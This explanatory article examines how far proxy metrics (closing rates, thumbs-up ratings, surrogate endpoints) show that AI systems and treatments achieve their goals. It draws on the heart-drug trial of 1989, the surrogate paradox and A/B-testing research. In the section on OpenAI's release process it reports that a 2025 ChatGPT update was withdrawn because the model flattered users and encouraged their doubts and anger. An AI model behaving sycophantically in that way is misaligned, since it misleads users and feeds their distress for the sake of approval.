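# Proxy metrics as evidence that a system achieves its intended goal

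## Goals, metrics and the step from one to the other

A proxy metric is a number that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Economists use income per head as a proxy for living standards, and doctors use height and weight as a proxy for body fat. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) judge a chatbot by its thumbs-up rate, a coding tool by the tests its programs pass, and a support assistant by the share of chats it closes. They often conclude from these numbers that the system achieves its intended goal, but they can measure a proxy perfectly and still be wrong about what it stands for.

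*Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021), a machine learning textbook, explains measurement using the example of a maths exam. A teacher wants to know how good each student is at maths. Nobody can observe ability directly, so the teacher sets an exam and marks it. If the exam is good, students with more ability get higher marks. Ability is a construct, an abstract property that people can measure only through indicators. Helpfulness and health are also constructs. The mark is a metric, a quantity computed from observations by a stated rule, in this case by adding up points for correct answers.

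A system's goal is the outcome its operator deploys it to bring about, such as customers having their problems solved. A proxy metric, or proxy, is a metric used in place of a goal that is harder, slower or impossible to measure. A proxy is also a deployment metric if the developer relies on it to decide whether to release, keep or change the system, or to report that the system succeeds in use.

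In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) describe customer support chat assistants at their employer, the bank Nubank. One of the bank's deployment metrics is the self-service rate, the fraction of support requests that automated channels resolve without passing the customer to a human. Nubank tests new versions of an assistant in two ways. The first is offline evaluation, which uses a fixed set of tasks and no live users. Language models score the assistant's answers in real or simulated conversations, and the bank drops versions that look unpromising. The second is an A/B test, which assigns users at random to two versions and compares the results. Nubank starts each version on a small share of its traffic, often 1%, and then increases the share.

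An assistant that answers "Where is my card?" had a self-service rate 29 percentage points higher than the older system's. Gupta and colleagues infer from this that more customers resolved their issues without human help. They may well be right, but a chat log records whether a customer went on to a human agent, not necessarily whether the card arrived.

### A support assistant in numbers

This example is invented so that both the metric and the goal are visible. An assistant handles 1,000 chats, closes 600 itself and hands the other 400 to human staff.

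| | Chats | Problem solved | Problem not solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 600 | 480 | 120 |
| Handed to a human | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| All chats | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |

The metric is the share of chats closed without a human, which is 60%. The goal is for customers to have their problem solved, and 72% of them do. The metric wrongly counts 120 customers who left without a solution and leaves out 240 whom the human staff helped. These errors partly cancel (600 − 120 + 240 = 720), so 60% is closer to 72% than the size of the errors would suggest. In practice, the firm would see only the "Chats" column.

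The metric's error also depends on how the firm states its goal. If the firm wanted to know how many customers the assistant helps without any human, the answer would be 48%, and the metric would be 12 points too high instead of 12 points too low.

### Why developers use proxies at all

A streaming service that wants subscribers to stay for a year has to wait a year to find out whether they did. A product team's north star metric is the long-term measure it treats as closest to its goal, and *Pareto optimal proxy metrics* (2023) describes teams using such metrics to decide which features to launch. Waiting does not always help. Chou, who works at Netflix, points out in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) that a subscription service can see who is still a member when an experiment ends, but that most product changes shift retention too little for an ordinary experiment to detect.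 The number of users an experiment needs grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. Engagement reacts more strongly to product changes, which makes it attractive as a proxy.

Other goals concern events that are rare or that take an expert to recognise. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), domain experts reviewed a customer-support agent's conversations. They found a critical-error rate of 0.7% in 722 segments, which is only about five errors, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.6%. They also reviewed another 747 interactions, split between the new agent and a control, and found at least one consultation error in 9.3% of the new agent's. The agent's automation rate, 80.8% in its A/B test, is much easier to collect because a computer can count it, but nobody could work out the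 error rate from it.

Success can also be visible only to the user. A customer who gets advice in a chat usually finds out whether it worked after the chat is over, and has little reason to come back and report it. Complaints reveal some failures, but Zhang and Esposito (2026) note in *Reliability of AI Agents* that only some of the users who meet a failure complain.

Some goals are poorly defined, such as a school's aim to improve "academic success" or a hospital's aim to improve its "quality of care". In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) observe that organisations with such goals turn to outcomes they already record, such as graduation or hospital readmission. Healthcare providers looking for the patients in greatest need have used software that predicts each patient's future costs, because billing records already include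 costs. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan (2025) found the same reliance on available data in interviews with fifteen data scientists in education and healthcare.

### Comparison, effect and attainment

People use metrics to support three kinds of claims: that one system serves the goal better than another (comparison), that a change advanced the goal (effect), and that a system meets the goal to a stated degree (attainment).

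A metric can support a comparison between two systems without supporting a claim that either achieves its goal. Suppose a rival to the invented assistant closes 45% of the same kind of chats, and that with either assistant, customers get a solution in 80% of the chats it closes and 60% of those it hands over. If *m* is the share closed, the share solved is 0.8*m* + 0.6(1 − *m*), or 0.6 + 0.2*m*. That comes to 72% for the original assistant and 69% for the rival, so the assistant that closes more chats also solves more problems. But the 60% of chats that the original closes is not the share of problems solved, and its 15-point lead in closed chats corresponds to a lead of only 3 points in solved problems. Even the comparison depends on the 80% and 60% rates holding for both assistants. Where they do not hold, a new version can close more chats while fewer problems are solved.

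In *K-Bench*, Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave nine AI models 178 requests that their company's product had received from scientists. Three other runs of language models acted as judges and scored the results using a written guide, on which 8 meant work that a scientist would accept with minor edits. The judges largely agreed on the order of the models, but their scores differed by as much as a full point on average, so zero, one or two models reached 8 depending on the judge. Most claims that one model did better than another therefore hold whichever judge is used. The exception is at the top of the table, where GPT-5.6 Sol has the highest average but two of the three judges score Claude Opus 5 higher. A claim that a model does acceptable work depends on the judge, and because no human scored any of the runs, nobody knows where a scientist would have put the line.

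The pattern is older than language models. *Position* (2025), a paper on how to test AI, reports that when researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks, the ranking of the models held up but their accuracy scores did not. It adds that such rankings are stable only among models trained on the same data. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of AI systems that fix software faults, similarly concludes that the share of faults these systems resolve in tests supports controlled comparison but does not by itself establish real-world capability.

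A comparison alone cannot support a claim about an effect. Hardt and Recht illustrate this with young drivers. Records can show whether 16-year-olds have more accidents than 18-year-olds, but not whether raising the driving age by two years would prevent accidents, since 18-year-olds may be safer only because of their two years of practice. Similarly, an assistant may close more chats in a firm's app than on its website only because app users ask easier questions, in which case moving it from the website to the app would gain nothing.

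An A/B test assigns users at random, so the two groups differ only by chance and in the version they get. But it measures only the effect on the metric. If a new version closes more chats, the firm has good evidence that the version caused the increase, but it still has to argue that more customers got help.

People can make the same mistake with predictive systems, because a model can forecast an outcome accurately without improving it. Liu and colleagues cite a study suggesting that Wisconsin's system for flagging pupils likely to drop out had weak or no effects on student success. They also cite a six-year randomised trial of data-driven advising at Georgia State University, in which the graduation rate rose by 7 percentage points. The trial can support a claim about an effect on graduation because it measured graduation itself.

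### Noise, gap and drift

Noise is variation by chance. If the invented assistant closes 60% of chats in the long run, the rate in a batch of 1,000 will usually be between 57% and 63%. Real evaluations often use far smaller batches. Zhang and Esposito studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Human reviewers scored the recordings in batches of mostly 68 to 335. The share of interviews with a critical failure ranged from zero to 11.1% between batches, and Zhang and Esposito estimated the chance error of a single batch at one to two percentage points. More data reduces noise. With 10,000 chats, the assistant's rate would usually be within one percentage point of 60%.

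More data does not narrow the gap between a proxy and its goal. Even after a million chats, the assistant's 60% would still be 12 points below the 72% of problems solved. Hardt and Recht make this point about the target variable, the recorded outcome that a model learns to predict. A model meant to predict who will commit a crime has to learn from arrests or convictions, which depend on whom the police watch. More records make the model better at predicting arrests or convictions rather than crimes.

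A gap between metric and goal can also come from counting the wrong events. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 16.1% of a business-analysis agent's logged turns were not real traffic but came from an internal test account and from clicks on suggested prompts. The system answered those clicks with reports stored in advance, and only 0.2% failed to complete, compared with 7.9% for real traffic. Counting those clicks would have made the agent look more dependable than its users found it.

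Whether a gap between a metric and its goal matters depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw from the metric. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support that conclusion for a particular use. Hardt and Recht warn that no simple formal test establishes validity.

The gap between the metric and the goal can also change after deployment. Suppose the firm with the hypothetical assistant launches a new product, and the assistant answers questions about it fluently but wrongly. It still closes 600 chats in 1,000, but now only 300 of those customers have their problem solved. The human staff solve 240 as before, so the share solved drops to 54%. The metric stays at 60%, but it now overstates the share solved by 6 points instead of understating it by 12. Pressure to improve the metric can have a similar effect. This is the concern behind Goodhart's law, the claim that a statistical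 regularity tends to break down once people use it for control.

Changes in how a metric is measured can do as much harm as changes in the world. In Zhang and Esposito's study, two of the reviewers scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations apart. The raw scores levelled off when the stricter one joined, but after correcting for who was scoring, the researchers found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations. They also found that the agent's reliability shifted between the firm's logged updates. They estimated that after about five weeks, the uncertainty in an old evaluation was as large as the biggest difference they had seen an update make. They call this estimate imprecise because it reflects a handful of sudden changes, and their paper is preliminary.

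For the invented assistant, a closing rate of 60% alone is compatible with any share of solved problems from zero to 100%. If the firm followed up the closed chats and found the problem solved in 80% of them, the overall share would have to be between 48% and 88%. Following up the remaining chats would give the exact share, but a firm that could follow up every chat would not need a proxy. Researchers disagree about what a developer without complete follow-up must know, beyond the metric's value, to draw a conclusion about the goal.

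## The case for metrics that are easy to measure, and how developers choose them

A product team often has only weeks to decide whether to release a new version, and it will use whatever evidence it has by then. Defenders of easy-to-measure metrics therefore compare a thumbs-up rate or a closing rate with what the team would otherwise rely on, often a hunch, rather than with complete knowledge of the goal. A metric that tracks the goal imperfectly can still lead to better decisions than guessing.

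### Speed, sensitivity and discipline

Developers can get results from easy metrics soon enough to act on them. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by May 2025 OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, had made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in about a year. If the company had waited a year after each update to see which users stayed, it would have replaced most of those versions before it had results for them.

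They also pick up changes too small to show in retention, which is the problem Chou described at Netflix. A common rule of thumb is that an A/B test needs 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² users in each group, where *p* is the share of users who do something and *d* is the change the team wants to detect. If 90% of a service's subscribers renew each month and a new feature raises that to 90.1%, the test needs about 1.4 million users per group. If the same feature raises the share of users who finish a task from 60% to 61%, about 38,000 per group are enough. *From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg and colleagues, 2026) reports that retention gets even harder to move as a product matures. The paper grew out of a roundtable of people who run experiments at technology companies and universities.

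A third advantage is comparison. A fixed test gives every system the same tasks, so anyone can repeat it and compare one company's model with another's, whereas two deployments may differ in their interface, instructions and users. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) respond to this argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*. They accept that such tests are a useful and often necessary proxy for what a model can do, but object that developers have prioritised comparability over validity. They imagine two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One passes each question straight to the model, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's medications and allergies first. A test of the model alone would give both clinics the same score, although their patients would get very different advice.

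Finally, a simple metric can limit wishful thinking. People who have spent months on a feature want it to work, and they can explain away a result they do not understand. One of the data scientists Guerdan interviewed had built a statistical model that combined several signals to estimate how engaged students were. Engineers and product managers distrusted the model when its estimates contradicted their beliefs about their new features. The data scientist found it easier to defend a single outcome that colleagues regarded as hard data. The drawback was that the data scientist stopped using the combined measure, despite thinking it was more valid.

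### Users who return or pay

Defenders can also argue that some easy metrics carry information that no outside judge has. A person who uses a writing assistant every day knows what they needed, what they did with the answer and how long the job would have taken without it, none of which an evaluator knows from reading the transcript. If the person keeps coming back, and especially if they keep paying, that is some evidence that the assistant is worth the time and money they spend on it. Economists call this inference revealed preference. A subscription has an advantage over a thumbs-up rating as evidence because the user has to spend money on it.

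Users sometimes see value or harm that developers miss. In *Results-Actionability Gap*, an interview study by van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), a researcher who works on voice interfaces for cars described test sessions in which the system did something only loosely related to the user's request. The technical staff thought this was a bug, but the user was pleased and said the system had done what they wanted. Another interviewee's team had tested a chatbot that seemed fine to its developers until a young Black woman told them it was patronising.

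In both cases, though, the developers learned this by listening to users. A count of return visits would have been harder to interpret. Chou and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose users start having longer sessions, which could mean that they are delighted or that they are stuck. They also note that people put off by an early bad experience may stay away even after the product improves. Retention can therefore lag behind the product's current quality, and the users who remain are disproportionately those it suited from the start.

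### What OpenAI reviewed before an update

OpenAI described in May 2025 how it decided whether to release a new version of the model behind ChatGPT. It reviewed four kinds of evidence:

- **Offline evaluations.** OpenAI scored the model on sets of tasks in areas such as maths, coding and chat, and on its personality and general usefulness. The company said it treated the results "as a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".
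- **Expert spot checks.** Experienced staff spent time talking to the model to catch problems that the automated tests and A/B tests might miss. They called these sessions "vibe checks".
- **Safety evaluations.** These mostly concerned harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also covered its answers on subjects such as suicide and health. For models that might be at the frontier of capability, OpenAI also checked whether they could help someone carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons.
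- **Small A/B tests.** OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users and looked at measures such as their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product.

OpenAI did not weigh these kinds of evidence equally. A bad result on the main safety evaluations could block a release. Tests for false statements and deception mostly served to track progress, and the impressions of expert testers had no fixed weight. The difference mattered in April 2025, when the offline evaluations and the A/B test looked good but some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the update, then withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger.

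OpenAI responded by planning to add guardrails while continuing to use proxies. It promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also planned tests for flattery and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. This is the company's own account, written within a week of the withdrawal, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI did that spring than of what it has done since.

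### Matching evidence to decisions

The roundtable paper generalises the point about roles. Its 21 authors include academics and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Netflix, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Spotify, and they label their main claims by how far they agreed on them. One widely shared claim is that evidence must be validated against its intended use. Chou and colleagues apply this mainly to simulated users, which are language models that stand in for people in an experiment, but the reasoning applies to any proxy.

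A proxy that ranks options correctly but exaggerates the differences, as the invented assistant's closing rate did, can still help a team choose which five of its fifty ideas to test on real users. But it cannot show whether a feature's benefit justifies its running costs. Chou and colleagues therefore expect a screening model only to separate promising ideas from poor ones, but expect a model that supports a release decision to estimate benefits and harms reliably. They recommend checking a screening model by testing a random sample of the ideas it rejects, because a team that tests only the accepted ideas won't discover good ones that were rejected.

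They picture the sources of evidence as a ladder. The lower rungs follow the order that Nubank uses, with offline evaluation first and then A/B tests for the versions that look promising. At the top are long experiments that keep some users on the old version to measure effects that build up over time. Not every decision needs evidence from every rung, and moving to a higher rung does not fix every problem. For example, a two-week A/B test of a coding agent might cover mostly routine debugging, and users might later start using the agent to move whole programs from one language or system to another. The test would not have measured how well the agent does that work, however many users took part.

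The paper also proposes giving each metric a clear role in decisions. A test of one debugging task may only help developers find and fix a weakness. Whether that weakness should stop a release depends on how often users encounter it and how much damage it does. A poor result on a test for a rare but harmful failure may justify blocking a release even when average quality has improved.

The authors disagreed about how to keep the number of metrics under control. AI products keep acquiring new uses, and each seems to need a new test, until nobody can interpret the results as a whole. Some authors wanted better infrastructure for running and inspecting large numbers of tests. Others wanted to measure how closely each metric is connected to a north star metric, such as long-term retention or revenue, so that teams would have a reason to drop the unconnected ones. The second approach requires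 more evidence than most teams have about their metrics, and it assumes that retention and revenue are the right targets.

All of this is the considered opinion of experienced people, many of whom work for companies that sell these products. The paper does not test whether teams that follow its advice make better decisions.

### How product teams choose their metrics

Interviews with practitioners suggest that few teams work in such an orderly way. Between February and May 2025, van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, for 45 to 60 minutes each, recruiting them through professional networks, social media and conferences. The interviewees worked in fields such as healthcare, law and education, at companies of all sizes, and mostly used models that other companies had trained. Because the sample was small and informal, the counts are better evidence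 that a practice exists than of how common it is.

Seventeen of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees collected feedback from users, 15 worked with experts in their field, 13 used automated tests and 12 began with vibe checks. One said that standard benchmarks were "bordering on useless" for their product. The interviewees looked for metrics that they could act on and that colleagues could understand. They tended to pick a few, whereas people who evaluate text-generating systems, interviewed for an earlier study, used as many metrics as they could find.

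A data scientist who worked on content moderation chose a metric called the F1 score because it gave "one number" that colleagues could grasp. The score combines precision, the share of flagged posts that break the rules, with recall, the share of rule-breaking posts that the system flags. If precision is *P* and recall is *R*, the score is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). A system with a precision of 90% and a recall of 50% scores 0.64, and so does a system with those two figures reversed. Users would notice the difference at once, because the first system misses half of the rule-breaking posts, while half of the posts that the second flags break no rules.

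Another interviewee's team could not agree on what it was trying to measure. The designers and product managers meant the user's experience, and the engineers meant something else. They settled on groundedness, which is whether an answer has support in the documents the customer supplied. It was the option the product managers understood best and people objected to least. Groundedness is worth having, but an assistant can quote the customer's documents faithfully and still not answer the question.

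Six interviewees doubted the value of simple signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. One who worked on legal research pointed out that an answer can go wrong in several ways and that a thumbs-down does not show which occurred. Some teams add a menu where users can pick the reason they are dissatisfied.

Seventeen of the 19 had trouble turning results into improvements, which is the finding most relevant to the practical defence. One reason is technical. A low score can come from the model, its instructions or the search system that feeds it documents, and the score alone is not enough to tell which. The other reason is that teams had not decided what a result would mean. The interviewee whose team had chosen groundedness asked colleagues what they would do if the score were 0.5, and whether they would withdraw the product. Nobody would answer, and the interviewee suspected that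 the team might ignore a score it did not like. Even a metric that is available in time can fail to affect the decision, and it restrains wishful thinking only if the team has committed to a threshold before seeing the score.

Van der Maden and colleagues conclude that vibe checks and other forms of human judgement are a necessary response to unpredictable systems, and that researchers should help teams make them more systematic instead of trying to replace them. OpenAI's experience in April 2025 fits this view. The interviews cannot show whether it is correct, because they record what practitioners believe about their methods and not how often the vibe checks were right.

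### How data scientists choose what to predict

People who build predictive models face a similar choice when they pick a target variable. In Guerdan's interviews from late 2023, fifteen data scientists first described a project of their own. They then worked through an invented case, such as predicting which students were academically at risk, and chose among several recorded outcomes, both before and after seeing how well a model could predict each one.

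The interviewees weighed validity against four other criteria: how accurately a model could predict the outcome, how simple the target was to explain and maintain, whether it would carry over to other institutions, and what it would cost. They tended to be most flexible about validity. Several had firm cut-offs for accuracy. One would proceed only if a model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one at least 70% of the time, where guessing would do so 50% of the time. No comparable number exists for validity, and Guerdan suggests that this is why people hold it to a looser standard.

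A data scientist working on diabetes made this kind of trade. They wanted to predict health complications and began with heart disease, but it proved too difficult, so they switched to kidney function, which the model predicted better. But kidney function was closely related to measurements the model already took as inputs, so the better score was not clear evidence that the model could predict future complications. The data scientist accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and said they would have been stricter in a clinic. A team that makes several such changes, each reasonable by itself, can gradually lower its standard of validity, which Guerdan calls "standard erosion."

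Developers also chose metrics based on precedent. One team that built software for marking essays on a six-point scale adopted the most prominent accuracy measure in the research literature. The model that did best on this measure almost never gave a six, because predicting middling marks was safer. Some pupils rewrote an essay dozens of times without getting the six they wanted. The team then switched to a measure that left some chance of a six.

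Some data scientists did take validity seriously. One wanted to know whether changes to an online learning platform helped weak readers, but had proper reading-test scores from only a few schools. They trained a model to estimate reading ability from how pupils handled an early lesson, and checked its estimates against the available scores before using it on the other pupils. Another had built a model to flag patients who might have coeliac disease. Its training data came from patients whom doctors had chosen to test, usually because they already looked ill, but the clinic meant to use the model on everybody. The data scientist could not solve this problem and abandoned the project, even though the model's measured accuracy was high.

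### Whose goal a metric is evidence about

When a team replaces one measure with another that is easier to get, it can also change whose interests it is measuring. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes such a case at an American company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. One of the two researchers worked in the parent company's data science team for six months in 2017. The company wanted to sell better leads so that dealers would remain its customers. Staff first defined a good lead as one that a given dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. It redefined a good lead as a person with a score above 500 and tried to predict who those people were. The models did little better than chance on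 leads near the threshold, and the company halted the project.

The company wanted to keep its dealers, the dealers wanted borrowers they could finance, and the borrowers presumably wanted loans they could afford. Each new proxy was an attempt to track the dealers' goal, and through it the company's, but none measured how the borrowers fared.

Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the same concern about telemetry, the data that a product records automatically as people use it. They respond to the argument that companies already measure what matters through telemetry and A/B tests. Clicks, retention and task completion, they say, are evidence about whether a system achieves the deployer's goals, but users also need to be able to check answers and to have the system's help in noticing and correcting misunderstandings. Those needs can go unmet even while all of the deployer's metrics improve. Their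 own data concern benchmarks, not telemetry. They found that none of the 16 benchmarks they examined scored whether a system helps its user verify its output.

Suppose that each chat the invented support assistant closes saves the firm £4 in staff time. If the firm's goal is to save staff time, the 600 closed chats measure success almost directly, and the saving is £2,400. If the goal is to solve customers' problems, the same 600 chats include 120 failures, so the count is weaker evidence of success.

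A metric can also mislead the deployer. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that the usual measures for AI agents, such as the share of tasks completed and the number of turns taken, penalize an agent for asking a question even when the question is needed. In their example, a manager tells a payroll agent to give Sarah a bonus without specifying the amount or which Sarah. An agent that guesses looks more efficient than one that asks, but a wrong guess leaves the employer worse off too.

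Defenders of telemetry have a good argument that it can serve users as well as the deployer. If users can tell whether a product helps them and are free to leave, a company that fails them will lose them, so its retention figures depend on their goals as well as its own. The alternative is for an outside expert to decide what users ought to want. Researchers may think that an assistant should help people check its answers, but many users may prefer a short reply to one full of caveats, and their choices deserve some weight. A company can also measure neglected needs directly and use those measures as guardrail metrics. Vishwarupe and colleagues partly accept this position, since they do not claim that telemetry is wrong and would welcome efforts to standardise the evaluations that practitioners already run.

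Retention is weaker evidence that a product helps when the person who decides to keep it is not the person it is supposed to help, or decides mostly on other grounds. A bank's customers may stay because of its fees or loans and put up with a poor chat assistant, so their staying is weak evidence about the assistant. An employee may use a tool every day because the employer bought it.

Some people affected by a system never use it. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) proposes that an organisation ask everyone with a stake in a system what matters to them before it chooses any metric. Its example is a publicly owned rail operator that plans to use AI to rank job applicants. The vendor advertises speed and consistency. Staff might ask whether the tool saves time or creates rework, and whether it shifts liability to front-line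 workers. Another question is who benefits and who takes on new risks. Telemetry could help with the question about time, because the operator can see how long recruiters take when they use the tool. But it contains almost nothing about good applicants whom the tool ranked near the bottom. To find out how many there are, the operator would have to interview a random sample of the people it would otherwise have rejected, as Chou and colleagues recommend for screening models.

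## The view that a proxy must have predicted the goal in past experiments

Many clinical trial statisticians, and many people who run online experiments, want every proxy to be checked against the goal. They trust a proxy when the changes that moved it in past experiments also moved the goal. They call a proxy a surrogate when they use it to infer how a treatment or product change affects the goal. A team can run a similar check on a screening model by testing a random sample of the ideas it rejected to see how often it was wrong.

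The usual evidence for a proxy is weaker than this. It is a correlation across users, in which those who score high on the proxy also tend to do well on the goal. Suppose a streaming service has 1,000 subscribers. Half watch a lot and 95% of them renew, while the other half watch little and 80% renew, for 875 renewals in total. The service then starts playing the next episode automatically, and 200 light viewers become heavy viewers. If watching more makes people renew, renewals should rise to 905. But heavy viewers may renew more often because they like the programmes, and automatic play does not make anyone like them more, so renewals would stay at 875. The service's old records fit both forecasts, and only an experiment that measures viewing and renewals can show which is right.

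### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors had a surrogate for the risk of death after a heart attack that was better supported than most product metrics. Heart attack survivors with premature beats from the heart's lower chambers are more likely to die suddenly, and several drugs could suppress these beats. But *Preliminary report* (1989) notes that nobody knew whether the drugs also reduced the risk of death.

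After a pilot study gave encouraging results, the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute set up a full trial. According to Veeva's register entry, *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 27 clinical centres began enrolling patients in June 1987 and planned to recruit 4,400. The patients had survived a heart attack and had at least six premature heartbeats an hour, with mild symptoms or none.

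Before randomly assigning treatment, the doctors gave each patient the drugs openly to see whether they suppressed the arrhythmia. By 30 March 1989 they had tested 2,309 patients this way, and *Preliminary report* records initial suppression in 1,727 of them (75%). Only patients who responded went on to the main trial, where they were randomly assigned a drug or a placebo and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The design therefore favoured the surrogate, since the drugs had already improved it in everyone who entered the main trial.

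On 11 April 1989, the safety monitoring board reviewed the results so far. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, an editorial, describes the board's surprise at the number of deaths among patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide. The investigators stopped giving both drugs that month. Journal Watch summarises the final count. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), which is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients in the drug groups and 16 in the placebo groups.

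The investigators continued with the third drug, moricizine, and changed the entry rules to recruit higher-risk patients. They stopped that trial early too, after an excess of cardiac deaths in the first two weeks of treatment (*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, 1992). The American College of Cardiology's *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010) concludes that doctors should stop using treatments designed solely to suppress these arrhythmias in such patients.

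The case for the surrogate had included a strong correlation across patients, a plausible account of how the drugs would help, and a promising pilot study. But it took the trial, which measured deaths, to show that the drugs killed people.

### Prentice's criterion and the surrogate paradox

In the year of the first results, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal criterion for a surrogate. If *T* is the treatment, *S* the surrogate and *Y* the outcome that matters, the criterion is:

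P(*Y* | *S*, *T*) = P(*Y* | *S*)

The surrogate is meant to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome, so that, given the surrogate, the outcome is independent of the treatment. For example, a doctor who knows how many premature heartbeats a patient has should learn nothing more about the patient's chance of survival from hearing which pill they took.

More patients died on the heart drugs than on placebo. Fewer should have died if the drugs met this criterion and if fewer premature beats meant a lower risk of death, so at least one of these assumptions was false. The excess of deaths from arrhythmia suggests that the drugs suppressed the premature beats but also provoked more dangerous rhythms.

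The criterion is hard to check. A researcher needs a trial that measured the outcome, and that trial has already shown whether its treatment works. The surrogate is therefore useful only for the next treatment, which may work differently. Comparing patients with the same surrogate value can also mislead, even in a well-run trial, because only the treatment is assigned at random. A patient who has few premature beats on placebo may be healthier than one who needs a drug to have so few.

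Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate, and better surrogate values go with better outcomes, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. This could happen with the invented support assistant if the firm released a new version that hides the button for reaching a person.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 600 chats, 480 solved (80%) | 800 chats, 520 solved (65%) |
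| Handed to a human | 400 chats, 240 solved (60%) | 200 chats, 120 solved (60%) |
| All chats | 1,000 chats, 720 solved (72%) | 1,000 chats, 640 solved (64%) |

The metric rises from 60% to 80%. At the old solution rates, the share of problems solved would rise to 76% (0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60%), but it actually falls to 64%.

Three conditions together rule out the paradox:

1. The change raises the metric.
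2. Under the old version, closed chats are solved more often than handed-over ones.
3. The change does not lower the share solved among closed chats or among handed-over chats.

If the third condition holds, customers get a solution in at least 80% of the chats the new version closes and at least 60% of those it hands over. The first two conditions mean that the new version also moves chats from the group with the lower rate to the group with the higher one. The overall share of customers who get a solution therefore cannot fall.

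The first condition holds here because the metric rises by 20 points. The second also holds, because under the new version 65% of closed chats are solved, compared with 60% of handed-over ones. The third fails because the share solved among closed chats drops from 80% to 65%. At the old rates, closing more chats would have added 40 solved problems, but the drop removes 120, leaving 80 fewer than before. Prentice's criterion fails for the same reason. It is stricter than the third condition because it requires the solution rates to stay the same, so even a rise would violate it.

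One possible explanation for the numbers is that staff would have solved the problem for 120 of the 200 customers who would have reached a person under the old version, but with the button hidden, most of them give up and only 40 get a solution. The firm could discover this without following up every chat, because contacting 200 customers from each version's closed chats would usually be enough to detect a drop as large as 15 points.

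### The surrogate index

A single surrogate often misses part of what a change does, so researchers have tried using several at once. Susan Athey, Raj Chetty and two co-authors developed the best-known method, the surrogate index. It requires an experiment that recorded short-term measures, such as clicks and visits in the first month, and separate historical records of both those measures and the long-term outcome. The analyst uses the historical records to build a model that predicts the outcome from the short-term measures, then applies the model to each person in the experiment. The difference in average predicted outcome between the treatment and control groups is the estimated long-term effect.

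The method rests on three assumptions. First, chance alone decided who got which version in the experiment, which an A/B test ensures. Second, the short-term measures as a set meet Prentice's criterion, meaning that once the analyst knows all of them, the version a person received gives no further information about the outcome. (The analyst may also take into account facts recorded beforehand, such as a person's age.) Third, the short-term measures predict the outcome in the experiment the same way they did in the historical records.

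The false forecast of 76% for the support assistant came from a surrogate index with only one short-term measure, whether a chat was closed. It failed because that measure did not capture everything that hiding the button did to customers. The firm could add a second measure, such as whether the customer got in touch again within a week. Customers who could not reach a person might often come back, and the index would then count many of their problems as unsolved. It would still miss customers who gave up for good. The firm cannot establish from the experiment alone that its list of measures is complete, because nobody has seen the long-term outcome yet.

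### Choosing a proxy from past A/B tests

Unlike most drug researchers, large technology companies have hundreds of similar randomised experiments on the same product. They can measure how often a proxy and a north star metric moved together, without first assuming that the proxy captures a product change's whole effect. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), working at Google and Google DeepMind, did this with 307 A/B tests of a large recommendation system in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*.

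They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between what a team will see, the measured effect on the proxy, and what it wants to know, the true effect on the north star. This works out as:

*q* = *r* / √(1 + *e*/*v*)

Here *r* is the correlation, across tests, between the true effects on the proxy and on the north star, *v* is the variance of the true effects on the proxy, and *e* is the variance of the chance error in measuring one such effect. A proxy scores well if the true effects on it correlate strongly with those on the north star and vary more than the chance error does.

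The best proxy depends on the size of the test, because *e* shrinks as the number of users grows. In an invented example, one proxy agrees closely with the north star (*r* = 0.8) but is noisy (*e*/*v* = 3), so its quality is 0.40. Another agrees less well (*r* = 0.5) but is precise (*e*/*v* = 0.21), so its quality is 0.45. In a test with ten times as many users, the first proxy's quality rises to 0.70 and the second's to only 0.49.

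*r* is hard to estimate because nobody observes true effects. Correlating the measured effects on the two metrics across past tests can make a proxy look much better than it is, because both measurements come from the same users. If chance puts more enthusiasts in the group that gets the new version, clicks and return visits will both be higher in that group even if the change did nothing. A team that had tested only useless changes could therefore still find a strong correlation between the two metrics.

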